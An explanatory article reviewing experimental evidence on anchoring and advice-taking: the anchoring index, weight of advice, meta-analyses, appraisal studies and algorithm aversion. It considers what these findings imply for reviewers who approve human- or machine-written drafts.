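# Do pre-written drafts anchor the people who review them? The experimental evidence

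## How a first answer can move a final one, and how the movement is measured

Anchoring is the drift of a person's judgment towards a number, answer or text they encountered beforehand, called the anchor. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions, but it is relevant to any office, clinic or court where one party prepares a decision and another signs it. A draft is an anchor in the form of a proposed decision, answer or text, written by a person or a machine, that a reviewer can approve, edit or reject.

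Suppose two officials read the same application for home care. The first sees only the medical evidence and grants 20 hours a week. The second sees the same evidence with a note on top proposing 40 hours, and grants 28. The note may have raised the award by 8 hours. But the second official may be more generous, or may have reasoned that the note's author had met the applicant and knew something the file left out. Experiments on anchoring are largely attempts to separate these explanations.

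### The wheel of fortune

The best-known experiment used an uninformative anchor. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They first spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participants. According to the LitCharts study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, they had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, and participants wrote down the number it landed on. Participants then said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number before giving their own best estimate. According to *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects* (Choplin and Tawney, 2010), the median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman added that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

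Later researchers kept both questions (higher or lower, then how much) but often dropped the wheel. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 people in the United States, asked the same question with 12 or 65 as the comparison number and got mean estimates of 26.36 and 48.22, respectively. These results are close to the original ones, but the test is less clean because respondents may take a number in a survey question as a hint.

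An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. One group saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The students had time for only the first few multiplications. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that started with the large numbers and 512 in the group that started with the small ones.

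Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, adjust it, and stop too early. Some later work includes this explanation in the definition of anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial with reviewers of scientific papers, describes anchoring as adjustment that is typically too small. Calling an adjustment too small implies that the reviewer made a mistake. The measures below record only how far an answer moved, so showing that it moved too far towards the first answer requires a further argument.

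### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed the measure that most anchoring experiments use. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for new participants. This made the anchors about equally extreme relative to what people already believed, whether the question was about a river or a mountain, so they could pool the results across questions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds the study for simulated participants, reports that the original used 15 quantities and 156 Berkeley students, 53 of them in the calibration group.

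The anchoring index is the gap between the typical answers of the two anchored groups, divided by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (typical answer after high anchor − typical answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the two groups' answers were as far apart as the anchors. The *Twin-2K-500* figures give an index of about 0.41.

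The index can hide a difference in strength between the two anchors, which can be measured only by comparison with the calibration group. One of the 1995 questions asked for the length of the Mississippi. Students in the calibration group, who saw no anchor, gave a median of 800 miles. The median was 300 among those who had first compared the river with 70 miles and 1,500 among those who had compared it with 2,000. The index is 1,200 / 1,930, or 0.62. The low anchor moved the median 500 of the 730 miles between 800 and 70 (0.68), and the high anchor moved it 700 of the 1,200 miles between 800 and 2,000 (0.58).

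Choplin and Tawney write the same idea as an equation. An anchored estimate is a weighted average of the anchor and the estimate the person would have given unaided:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × unaided estimate

If w and the unaided estimate are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's cancels the unaided estimate and shows that the anchoring index equals w. For the wheel, a weight of 0.36 implies that the participants would have answered about 34 percent if left alone. That figure depends on the assumption that both numbers had the same weight, and the Mississippi medians suggest that the weights can differ.

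Once people have seen an anchor, they can no longer say what their unaided estimate would have been. Choplin and Tawney argue that asking for a number beforehand does not solve this, because that first number would itself influence the second. They instead asked 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains to mark the height of the Sears Tower on a drawing, between lines showing the heights of two other skyscrapers. Half of the passengers then compared the tower with 1,367 feet before estimating its height in feet. The other half gave their estimates without making the comparison, which let Choplin and Tawney work out how many feet a given pencil mark represented. The anchored passengers' estimates were on average 128 feet from the anchor, compared with 480 feet for the others, and the best-fitting w was 0.47.

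### Weight of advice

Research on how people use advice takes the more direct route and asks for a first estimate anyway. The participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If an official first writes down 20 hours, then opens a draft proposing 40 and settles on 28, the weight of advice is (28 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.4. Ignoring the draft gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The opening case has the same three numbers, but they can't be used to calculate a weight of advice because the 20 and the 28 came from different officials.

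Weight of advice is useful because it takes the person's first estimate into account. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to a model's prediction can mean that the person moved a long way toward it or was already close to it. Weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, so cases where reviewer and draft agree from the start drop out of the average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, an official who starts at 39, reads 40 and ends at 42 scores 3. The ratio can also be negative: an official who starts at 20, reads 40 and retreats to 10 scores −0.5. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues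 (2026) say in *Stuck on Suggestions* can mask the true size of the effect. They also describe a variant based on absolute distances, which always stays between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the move. On that variant, the official who retreats from 20 to 10 scores 0.25, the same as one who moves from 20 to 25.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* treats the final answer as an average of the person's first estimate and the advice, each weighted in proportion to how precise the person believes it to be. If they believe the advice is r times as precise as their own estimate, the right weight on the advice is r / (1 + r). A weight of 0.4 then corresponds to an r of two-thirds. Equal precision gives 0.5, which Rosbach and colleagues cite as generally rational for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. The right weight depends on the quality of the advice, so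 an official who knows that the drafts come from a better-informed colleague should give them a weight well above 0.5, and one who knows that they come from a faulty template should give them a weight near 0.

Researchers can calculate weight of advice only for people who gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion, a procedure known as judging first. Most reviewers open a file that already contains the draft. Their behaviour may differ, and only a comparison between groups can measure it.

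### From a spun number to a finished draft

The wheel experiment is unlike a caseworker's job because an arbitrary number carries no information, and everyone can see that if the experimenter makes the randomness obvious. A party's demand in court comes from someone with a stake in the outcome and some knowledge of the case. The chapter *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, gives a courtroom example in which a demand for 34 months rather than 12 led to sentences almost eight months longer. Dividing that difference by the 22 months between the demands gives an index of about 0.35, close to the wheel's. The causes may still differ, since a judge may think a heavier demand reflects a more serious case.

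*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) compared advice, which comes from someone who is supposed to be trying to help, with bare facts. It used a mobile game whose players predict things such as flight times and share prices. In 42 questions, players who opened an extra hint saw a true figure, such as a share's high or low from the previous week. In 12 others, the hint was a prediction that the experimenters had invented and attributed to a member of the game's staff. The invented predictions moved answers consistently further than the true figures. The mean anchoring index for the experiment was 0.61, against 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, and Yasseri and Reher interpreted it as irrational reliance on the hints. That interpretation is hard to accept in full, because last week's high for a share is some evidence of next week's price.

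A full draft is finished work as well as advice, so approving it saves the reviewer from writing, and changing it may mean giving reasons. The draft also contains many small choices, such as which facts to mention and in what order, and no single number measures movement on those. So the anchoring index and weight of advice work much better for a draft award of 40 hours than for the three paragraphs that justify it.

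An anchor can move a numerical estimate without changing the decision that follows. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a patient who might have a clot in the lung. Doctors who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1% put it at 23% on average, and those who first considered 90% put it at 53%. The two groups did not differ in the treatment they said they would choose. However, there were only three levels of treatment (waiting, testing, or treating and admitting) and most doctors chose tests, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

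### What agreement can and cannot show

When a machine prepares the draft, the reviewer may also show automation bias. This means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, so that its errors become the user's. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where the user misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, from errors of commission, where the user adopts a wrong output. In their experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted automation bias whenever wrong AI advice overturned a correct initial assessment, and found a rate of about 7%. The AI estimates still improved the experts' overall performance. Anchoring can also occur without automation bias. For example, an official who rightly starts at 20 and moves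 to 28 because a machine wrongly proposed 40 has been anchored, but has not accepted the machine's answer.

An approval rate cannot show whether drafts anchor reviewers. If officials sign 95 of every 100 drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the officials may not be reading them. Anchoring means that the same reviewers would have decided differently without the draft or with a different one, so evidence for it has to come from a comparison, preferably one that randomly assigns what each reviewer sees. Comparing reviewers who have a draft with reviewers who have none shows the overall effect of supplying drafts, including the effort saved. Comparing reviewers of a high draft with reviewers of a low draft on the same file shows whether the draft's content affects the decision. In Yasseri and Reher's experiment, players chose whether to open the extra hint, so those who opened it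 may have differed from those who did not. The comparison between high and low hints is cleaner because the experimenters assigned them at random.

### Three views of the pull

On the anchoring view, the first thing people see pulls their final judgments towards it, even if they are experts or have been warned. On the discounting view, reviewers give suggestions too little weight, or follow only those that suit them. On the information view, reviewers who move towards a draft are mostly responding reasonably to the information in it.

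All three views are consistent with a weight of 0.4, which is too much if the draft was worthless, too little if its author knew more than the reviewer, and about right if the author knew slightly less. The views can be tested against each other when the draft's worth is known. If people know that a number is random, the information view predicts that it will stop influencing them, while the anchoring view predicts that it will still have some influence. If an experimenter plants errors in otherwise good drafts, the anchoring view predicts that many will survive review, the information view predicts that reviewers will catch those they can easily check, and the discounting view predicts that reviewers will reject sound suggestions along with bad ones. The views also differ on whether experience protects a reviewer and on the remedy. A manager persuaded by the anchoring view would hide the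 draft until the reviewer had written down an answer, but one persuaded by the discounting view would worry that the reviewer would then defend that answer against a better draft.

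## The view that whatever comes first pulls the final judgment

If the anchoring view is right, experience and good intentions do little to protect a reviewer from a bad draft. Kahneman built the case for this view, and the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Birte Englich later extended it. They argue that the effect is large, occurs in almost any kind of numerical judgment, and extends to experts, among whom Englich and her colleagues include experienced judges. They also argue that people rarely notice the effect in themselves.

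Mussweiler and Strack propose that comparing a case with a number brings to mind facts that fit the number. An official who reads "40 hours" would think more about the applicant's falls and failing eyesight, and less about the daughter who lives next door. The official would then believe that the high award came from the evidence. Psychologists dispute this mechanism, but it would explain why a person might be anchored and sincerely deny it.

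### Estate agents and the listing price

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale reported the best-known test with professionals. They had estate agents and students tour a real house and appraise it, and gave different participants different listing prices. The appraisals rose with the listing price in both groups. Most anchoring experiments first ask participants whether the value is above or below the anchor. Northcraft and Neale skipped that question and included the listing price with the other information about the house, much as a draft is included in a file.

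The New Zealand finance site interest.co.nz describes a very similar experiment from Dan Ariely and Jeff Kreisler's book *Dollars and Sense*. In that account, 81% of the agents said the listing price had not affected their figure, compared with 63% of the non-experts. The agents may have been unaware of the influence, or they may have known that professionals are supposed to work from the market and given the answer expected of them. Either way, asking reviewers whether a draft swayed them is a poor way to find out.

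A listing price is not arbitrary, however, because sellers choose it and know things about the house that a visitor can miss. The participants had no reason to suspect tampering, so some reliance on the price was sensible. The experiment shows that a false price can influence professionals, but it can't show that they were wrong to consider the price at all.

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, measured the effect in 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics. Five experts first valued a flat from a short description, at an average of 217,000 zlotys. The 170 participants then read the same description with an added sentence that gave a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000. Those who saw the low price valued the flat at 195,882 on average, and those who saw the high price valued it at 267,508. The anchoring index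 is 0.46, close to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 0.49. The high price seems to have had the stronger effect, moving the average 65% of the way from 217,000 to the anchor, compared with 27% for the low price, but this comparison relies on a baseline from only five people.

Kazak and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that the effect appears regardless of experience. They correlated years of experience with each person's valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. If novices followed both prices and veterans ignored both, the novices' errors would largely cancel out and the correlation could still be close to zero. The errors of people with up to five years' experience were more spread out than those of their more experienced colleagues. Stronger anchoring among novices would produce that pattern, although novices may just be less consistent.

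A direct comparison suggests that expertise reduces anchoring somewhat. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 0.67 for estate agents and 0.86 for undergraduates. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, more precise prices influence amateurs more, but a very precise price, such as €978,781.63, can backfire with experts. Learning about anchoring seems to help less than expertise in property does. In *Anchor effects in appraisals* (2020), real estate students still showed the effect after a course that covered it.

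Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, tested a situation closer to reviewing a colleague's draft. He gave some appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert and gave others none. The groups differed in the direction that anchoring predicts, but not significantly, and Diaz suggested that anchoring may be more subtle than people generally believe. This poses a problem for the anchoring view, because an expert's valuation should influence appraisers at least as much as a number from a wheel would. Still, one non-significant result does not rule out a moderate effect.

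### Repeating the classic questions

Anchoring has held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike several well-known findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff, Vianello and colleagues, 2014) describes the Many Labs project, which retested 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Ten of the effects replicated consistently. It mostly made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or in the United States or elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that anchoring was one of five effects that were stronger than in the original experiments.

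The Many Labs researchers followed Jacowitz and Kahneman's procedure, except that they told people whether the quantity was larger or smaller than the anchor instead of asking them. They truthfully told one group that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants and another that it had fewer than 5 million. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compiles the raw answers to the four questions. The last column shows the anchoring index calculated from the mean answers.

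| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Mean after low anchor | Mean after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | more than 100 | fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | more than 200,000 | fewer than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | more than 2,000 | less than 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
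| San Francisco to New York (miles) | more than 1,500 | less than 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

Participants gave higher estimates after the high anchor than after the low one, although the literal content of the statements should, if anything, have had the opposite effect. Learning that Chicago has fewer than 5 million people can only rule out high answers, and learning that it has more than 200,000 can only rule out low ones. Because the statements were true, a supporter of the information view could say that people were right to use them. But to explain the estimates as reasonable inference, the supporter has to suppose that participants took the number as a hint that the truth was nearby.

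The LessWrong post also points out that the reported effect was larger than in the original study, even though the gaps between the groups were smaller. For Chicago, the typical answers of the two groups were 4.45 million apart in the original and 1.97 million apart in the replication. This comparison is rough because Jacowitz and Kahneman used medians. The post attributes the mismatch to how psychologists usually calculate effect size, which is to divide the gap between two groups by the spread of answers within them. An effect can therefore grow because people who saw the same anchor agree more closely, even if the anchor moved them less. The Many Labs statements may have contributed to this closer agreement by ruling out the most extreme answers.

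### Fifty years of experiments

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026), the largest summary of the research, uses the same kind of measure. It covers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons between a high anchor and a low one. It reports an average effect (Hedges' g) of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large.

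Hedges' g is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted slightly downwards for small samples:

g = (average after high anchor − average after low anchor) / standard deviation within the groups × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how much answers vary among people who saw the same anchor. Suppose officials review the same application with the same draft, and their awards have a standard deviation of 10 hours. A g of 0.825 then means that replacing a low draft with a high one raises the average award by about 8 hours. If the officials mostly agree and the standard deviation is 4 hours, the same g means an increase of only 3.3 hours.

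Another way to read g is to compare individuals. If the answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 80% of the people who saw the high anchor will answer above the average of those who saw the low one. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who saw the high anchor will give the higher answer about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the anchors had no effect.

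The confidence interval is narrow because so many results went into the average, and it does not describe the range of effects that a new experiment might find. Schley and Weingarten report an I² of 93.73%, which means that almost all the variation among the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 0.825 is therefore not enough to predict how strongly drafts will anchor the staff of a particular office.

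Published averages also tend to be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than those that don't. Schley and Weingarten describe the publication bias in this literature as extensive, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of the work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. Overturning the basic finding would take a great many unpublished experiments that found no effect.

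### Where the pull weakens

The same meta-analysis undermines the broadest form of the anchoring view, that any number seen first pulls the final judgment. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects or none for random numbers, for numbers that people saw only incidentally, and for anchors from another dimension, such as a percentage shown before a question about a sum of money. Effects were also smaller in studies that paid participants for accuracy or tried to counteract the bias.

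An incidental number is one that people see but are not asked to consider. In one experiment on incidental numbers, people estimated the price of a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97. The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* argues that the effects reported for such numbers do not hold up, and notes that the psychologist David Shanks and his colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 with a meta-analysis and new experiments. On this evidence, the case number at the top of an application is unlikely to affect how many hours of care an official awards.

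The weaker results for random numbers matter more, because the anchoring view's most famous demonstration, the wheel of fortune, used a random number. But random numbers do sometimes influence judgments. *Anchoring heuristic*, an entry on the site BehavioralEconomics.com, describes an experiment in which people multiplied the last three digits of their phone number by a thousand and later estimated house prices. The phone digits influenced the estimates even though everyone had seen a ten-minute presentation on the housing market.

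A draft has none of the features that weaken an anchor. It is on the same scale as the decision, the reviewer has to consider it, and its author presumably had reasons for it. The limits that Schley and Weingarten found therefore give little reason to expect that drafts won't influence reviewers. They do give some support to the information view, which predicts that people will move less towards less informative numbers.

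Comparisons between studies can mislead because experiments that pay their participants may also differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that deliberately varied many of these features. Anchoring was stronger when people were under mental load and when the anchors were more extreme. It was weaker when the anchors were a poorer guide to the true answer, when the researchers tried to counteract the bias, and among people who felt they knew more about the subject. Payment made little or no difference, which suggests that the smaller effects in studies with payment may have another cause.

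A page break between the anchor and the question also had little or no effect, so an office is unlikely to gain much by moving the draft to an earlier screen.

The result for extreme anchors is easy to misread. An outlandish draft may move awards by more hours than a plausible one, which would raise g, but by a smaller share of the distance to its own figure, which would lower the anchoring index.

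### What people will pay

Anchors have a weaker effect when people say what something is worth to them. In the standard procedure, an experimenter asks whether someone would buy an item for a certain sum, which may be the last two digits of their social security number, and then asks for the most they would pay. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.34. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.55 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of Schley and Weingarten's average. Earlier studies tended to report larger effects than later ones.

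The average correlation differed greatly between kinds of anchor. It was 0.21 for explicitly random numbers, 0.28 for fixed numbers that the experimenter did not explain, and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the item, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid. Drafts most closely resemble the relevant numbers, for which the same conversion gives a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the low overall average may understate the effect of drafts.

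This pattern fits the information view better than the idea that people follow any number put in front of them. But the information view predicts zero pull from random numbers, and the interval for them runs from 0.14 to 0.27. Some of the pull seems to remain even when people can see that the anchor is worthless.

The effect also varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, Li and colleagues' variance estimate implies that about 95% of them lie between −0.23 and 0.66. Anchoring may therefore be absent in some settings and strong in others. The average correlation was 0.31 in studies without financial incentives and 0.16 in those that gave every participant a decision with real money at stake. But incentives had no discernible effect once Li and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies.

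### Whether some people are easier to anchor

An organisation that accepted the anchoring view might try to assign reviews to people who resist anchors. Researchers have looked for such people for more than a decade and have linked susceptibility to anchoring with intelligence, narcissism and other traits, but many of their findings contradict one another. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, suspected that unreliable measurements caused the contradictions.

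If susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, a person who stays close to an anchor when estimating the length of a river should also stay close to the anchor for the number of births in a day. Röseler and colleagues checked this with data from 41 studies and 9,825 participants. They calculated up to four susceptibility scores for each study, then correlated each person's scores across questions. The average correlation was only 0.126. Of the 146 correlations, 33 exceeded 0.3, the level they treat as desirable for a reliable measure.

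A longer test can compensate for weakly related questions, because the noise in individual answers averages out. The studies typically used six questions, which, with an average correlation of 0.126 between questions, gives a reliability of about 0.46 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the conventional minimum of 0.7 would take 17 questions. But reliability alone would not make the test useful, because in the few studies with consistent scores, the people who looked easy to anchor mostly gave higher estimates than others. In an experiment that uses only high anchors, someone who habitually gives large numbers will appear to be anchored every time.

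An effect can be strong on average without showing stable differences between people. Röseler and colleagues suggest that anchoring may affect everyone about equally, that susceptibility may change rapidly, or that no such trait exists. The first possibility would fit the anchoring view well, but their data can't distinguish it from the other two. None of the data sets included experts, so the results don't show whether differences between professionals are more stable.

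Studies of advice-taking, in which people make a judgment before seeing the advice, do produce reliable individual scores. Röseler and colleagues excluded these studies because the scores measure how much someone favours outside advice over their own opinion. An organisation could use such a test to identify reviewers who defer to advice after forming a view, but no existing test can reliably identify the reviewers a draft would sway if they read it before forming one.

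## The view that reviewers discount, distrust or pick among suggestions

People who have already formed an opinion usually move less than halfway towards someone else's, even when the other person is just as likely to be right. On the discounting view, this reluctance is the main danger in reviewing, because reviewers will rewrite sound drafts, give up on a useful system after seeing it fail, or follow only the suggestions that match what they already believed. Some evidence from workplaces fits this view. Hospital staff leave many machine-drafted replies unused, and officials often override risk scores.

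### The judge-adviser experiment

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the design used to measure weight of advice, in which people answer a question before and after seeing advice. Researchers call the person answering the "judge". The adviser may be another participant, a supposed expert, the average of a crowd or an algorithm, and judge and adviser rarely meet. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), the questions are usually about topics such as the calories in food, the dates of historical events or the distances between cities.

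Rosbach and colleagues trace the weight-of-advice measure to Harvey and Fischer (1997). Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) explained the usual result as egocentric discounting, in which people give their own first estimate more weight than an adviser's of equal quality. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice. At that rate, an official who writes down 20 hours of home care and then reads a colleague's proposal of 40 would settle on 26.

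Soll and Larrick found that people often keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's outright, so an average of 30% doesn't mean that most people move 30% of the way. If seven officials in ten stayed at 20 hours and three switched to 40, the average weight would be 0.3 although nobody had compromised. Reviewers may likewise sign some drafts and rewrite others.

The usual standard for calling 30% too low is the 50% that suits advice as good as one's own estimate. Going halfway helps because the errors of two independent people partly cancel. Suppose that the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, that neither leans high or low, and that σ² is the variance of each one's errors. A judge who puts weight w on the advice then has

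error variance = (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.5σ². At w = 0.3 it is 0.58σ². The typical error is the square root of this, so a judge who goes halfway towards the advice cuts it by 29%, and one who goes 30% of the way cuts it by 24%. Discounting advice from an equal therefore loses little accuracy, and far less than ignoring it would.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, the largest summary of these experiments. The pooled average weight was 0.39 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.42), somewhat higher than 30%. They found signs of publication bias, with low weights apparently missing from the literature, so the real average may be lower.

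Despite the narrow interval, the weight judges gave to advice again varied widely between experiments. If the true weights follow a bell curve, Bailey and colleagues' variance estimates imply that 95% of them lie between about 0.07 and 0.71. Judges almost ignored the advice in some experiments and gave it more weight than their own answer in others.

How good the advice seemed was the only feature of the experiments that independently predicted the weight across the whole data set. Judges moved 48% of the way towards advisers who sounded expert or otherwise well informed, 37% towards those with a neutral description, and 32% towards those who sounded unreliable. The standard rises with the quality of the advice, so a weight of 48% may be further from it than it looks. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight is 80%, which would reduce the judge's error to 45% of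 its unaided level. A weight of 48% would reduce it only to 57%. Discounting is therefore most worrying where drafts are much better than the reviewers' own judgement.

The 32% figure fits poorly with this view, because people who mainly discount advice should give very little weight to an adviser they think is poor. Even useless advice can influence people. The true accuracy of the advice also did not independently predict how much people used it, although Bailey and colleagues could code accuracy for only 35% of the results. A judge who gets one estimate from a stranger has little information except the description.

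Discounting also depends on the question. With neutral advisers, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice when the question had one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% when the matter was subjective or uncertain, such as a sales forecast. An award of care hours is more like a forecast, because the file contains no correct number for the official to find. For such decisions, the judge-adviser experiments show little sign of general discounting.

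Professionals don't seem to discount advice much more than other people. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between student and non-student samples. In one of their data sets, 199 professionals estimated the costs of holidays and furniture and gave advice a weight of 0.40. Those professionals were working outside their fields, but Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors assessed cancer risk with help from an AI system and gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54.

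### Why people might favour their own answer

One proposed cause is that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's. The official who wrote 20 hours remembers the medical report and the daughter who lives next door, but sees only a number in the colleague's 40. In *Seeking advice*, Hütter and Ache (2016) build on this account and argue that people who can ask for further advice use it to reduce the imbalance. As some support for the explanation, Bailey and colleagues note that people take more advice when they say they know little about the subject or find the question hard.

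If reviewers discount suggestions because the reasons are missing, they should discount a full draft less than a bare number. A draft award can describe the applicant's falls, explain why the daughter can't help at night and then propose 40 hours. The reviewer then has the drafter's reasons and may not yet have any of their own. Experiments that supply only a number could therefore overstate how much reviewers discount finished drafts.

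The other main possible explanation for discounting is confidence, since judges who are surer of their first estimate take less advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists relied less on the AI system's estimates if they had more experience or were more confident when working alone. This is a mistake only if the confidence is misplaced, because an expert who is more accurate than most people should give outside advice less weight. A correlation between experience and independence can't show whether the experts gave the advice too little weight.

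Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that reputation makes the problem worse over repeated encounters, because bad advice leaves a stronger impression than good advice. People therefore treat an average adviser almost like a poor one. Bailey and colleagues see the same pattern in how little more weight people give to neutral advisers than to unreliable ones. A drafting system that is usually right could therefore lose its reviewers' trust after a few memorable mistakes.

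People also pick among opinions. Yaniv found that participants combining three to nine estimates, including their own, gave weight to those near their own and ignored distant ones, which he calls egocentric trimming. Ignoring outliers can improve accuracy if people measure distance from the middle of the group, but these participants measured it from their own estimates. Someone with a single draft has no group to compare it with. If the draft's figure is 40 and the official's own estimate is 20, either could be the outlier, but egocentric trimming would always discard the draft's. A draft figure of 24 that should have been 20 would attract much less suspicion.

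### Algorithms that people have seen fail

When the adviser is a machine, the discounting view adds the stronger claim that people prefer human judgment to an algorithm's, typically after seeing the algorithm err, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference algorithm aversion. Across five experiments, participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

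The participants had learned that the algorithm was imperfect but still better than the person. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. That reaction is hard to defend as reasonable, at least when the person's record is also visible, which makes this experiment some of the best evidence for the discounting view.

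In 2018 the same three researchers reported a way to reduce the aversion. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and some could adjust the algorithm's forecasts. People were considerably more willing to use the algorithm when they could change its output, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. How large an adjustment they were allowed made little difference, so they seem to have wanted some control but not to have needed much.

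Most drafts are editable, so this result suggests that reviewers will resist them less than they would resist a fixed score. It also means that an edit is poor evidence that the reviewer judged independently. Suppose an official who would have awarded 20 hours opens a draft of 40, changes it to 37 and signs. The file shows a correction, but the award is still 85% of the way from the official's own answer to the machine's. The chance to edit has kept a good recommendation in use if the draft was right, but if it was wrong, a small correction may have satisfied the official and left most of the error in place.

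However, the experimenters limited how much some participants could change, while an official can usually rewrite the whole draft. The participants also chose whether to use the algorithm in general, whereas a reviewer decides case by case. The 2018 result shows that a little control makes people more willing to start from a machine's answer, but it doesn't show how far they then move away from that answer when nothing restricts them.

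### Algorithms that people prefer

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. They used the judge-adviser design and told participants that the advice came from an algorithm or from other people. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, about 0.45. This is above the average of 0.39 for advice in general but still slightly below one half, so people can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still discount its advice.

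Most participants in these experiments had not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the conflict with the 2015 result. Logg and her co-authors also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, which is closer to a reviewer's position than choosing between two outside advisers. People who made forecasts professionally relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it.

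*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) tries to explain when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the MIT professor Jackson Lu and seven co-authors based this meta-analysis on 163 studies. They argue that people favour AI only when they believe it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to take account of the individual. Otherwise, people prefer the human, by half a standard deviation on average (95% interval 0.37 to 0.63).

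On this account, a caseworker might readily accept a system's calculation of an applicant's income but distrust the home care award it suggests. These awards depend on personal circumstances, such as whether the daughter next door works nights, and the caseworker may doubt that the system has considered them.

In the meta-analysis, appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so staff who praise a drafting system in a survey may use it less than their answers suggest.

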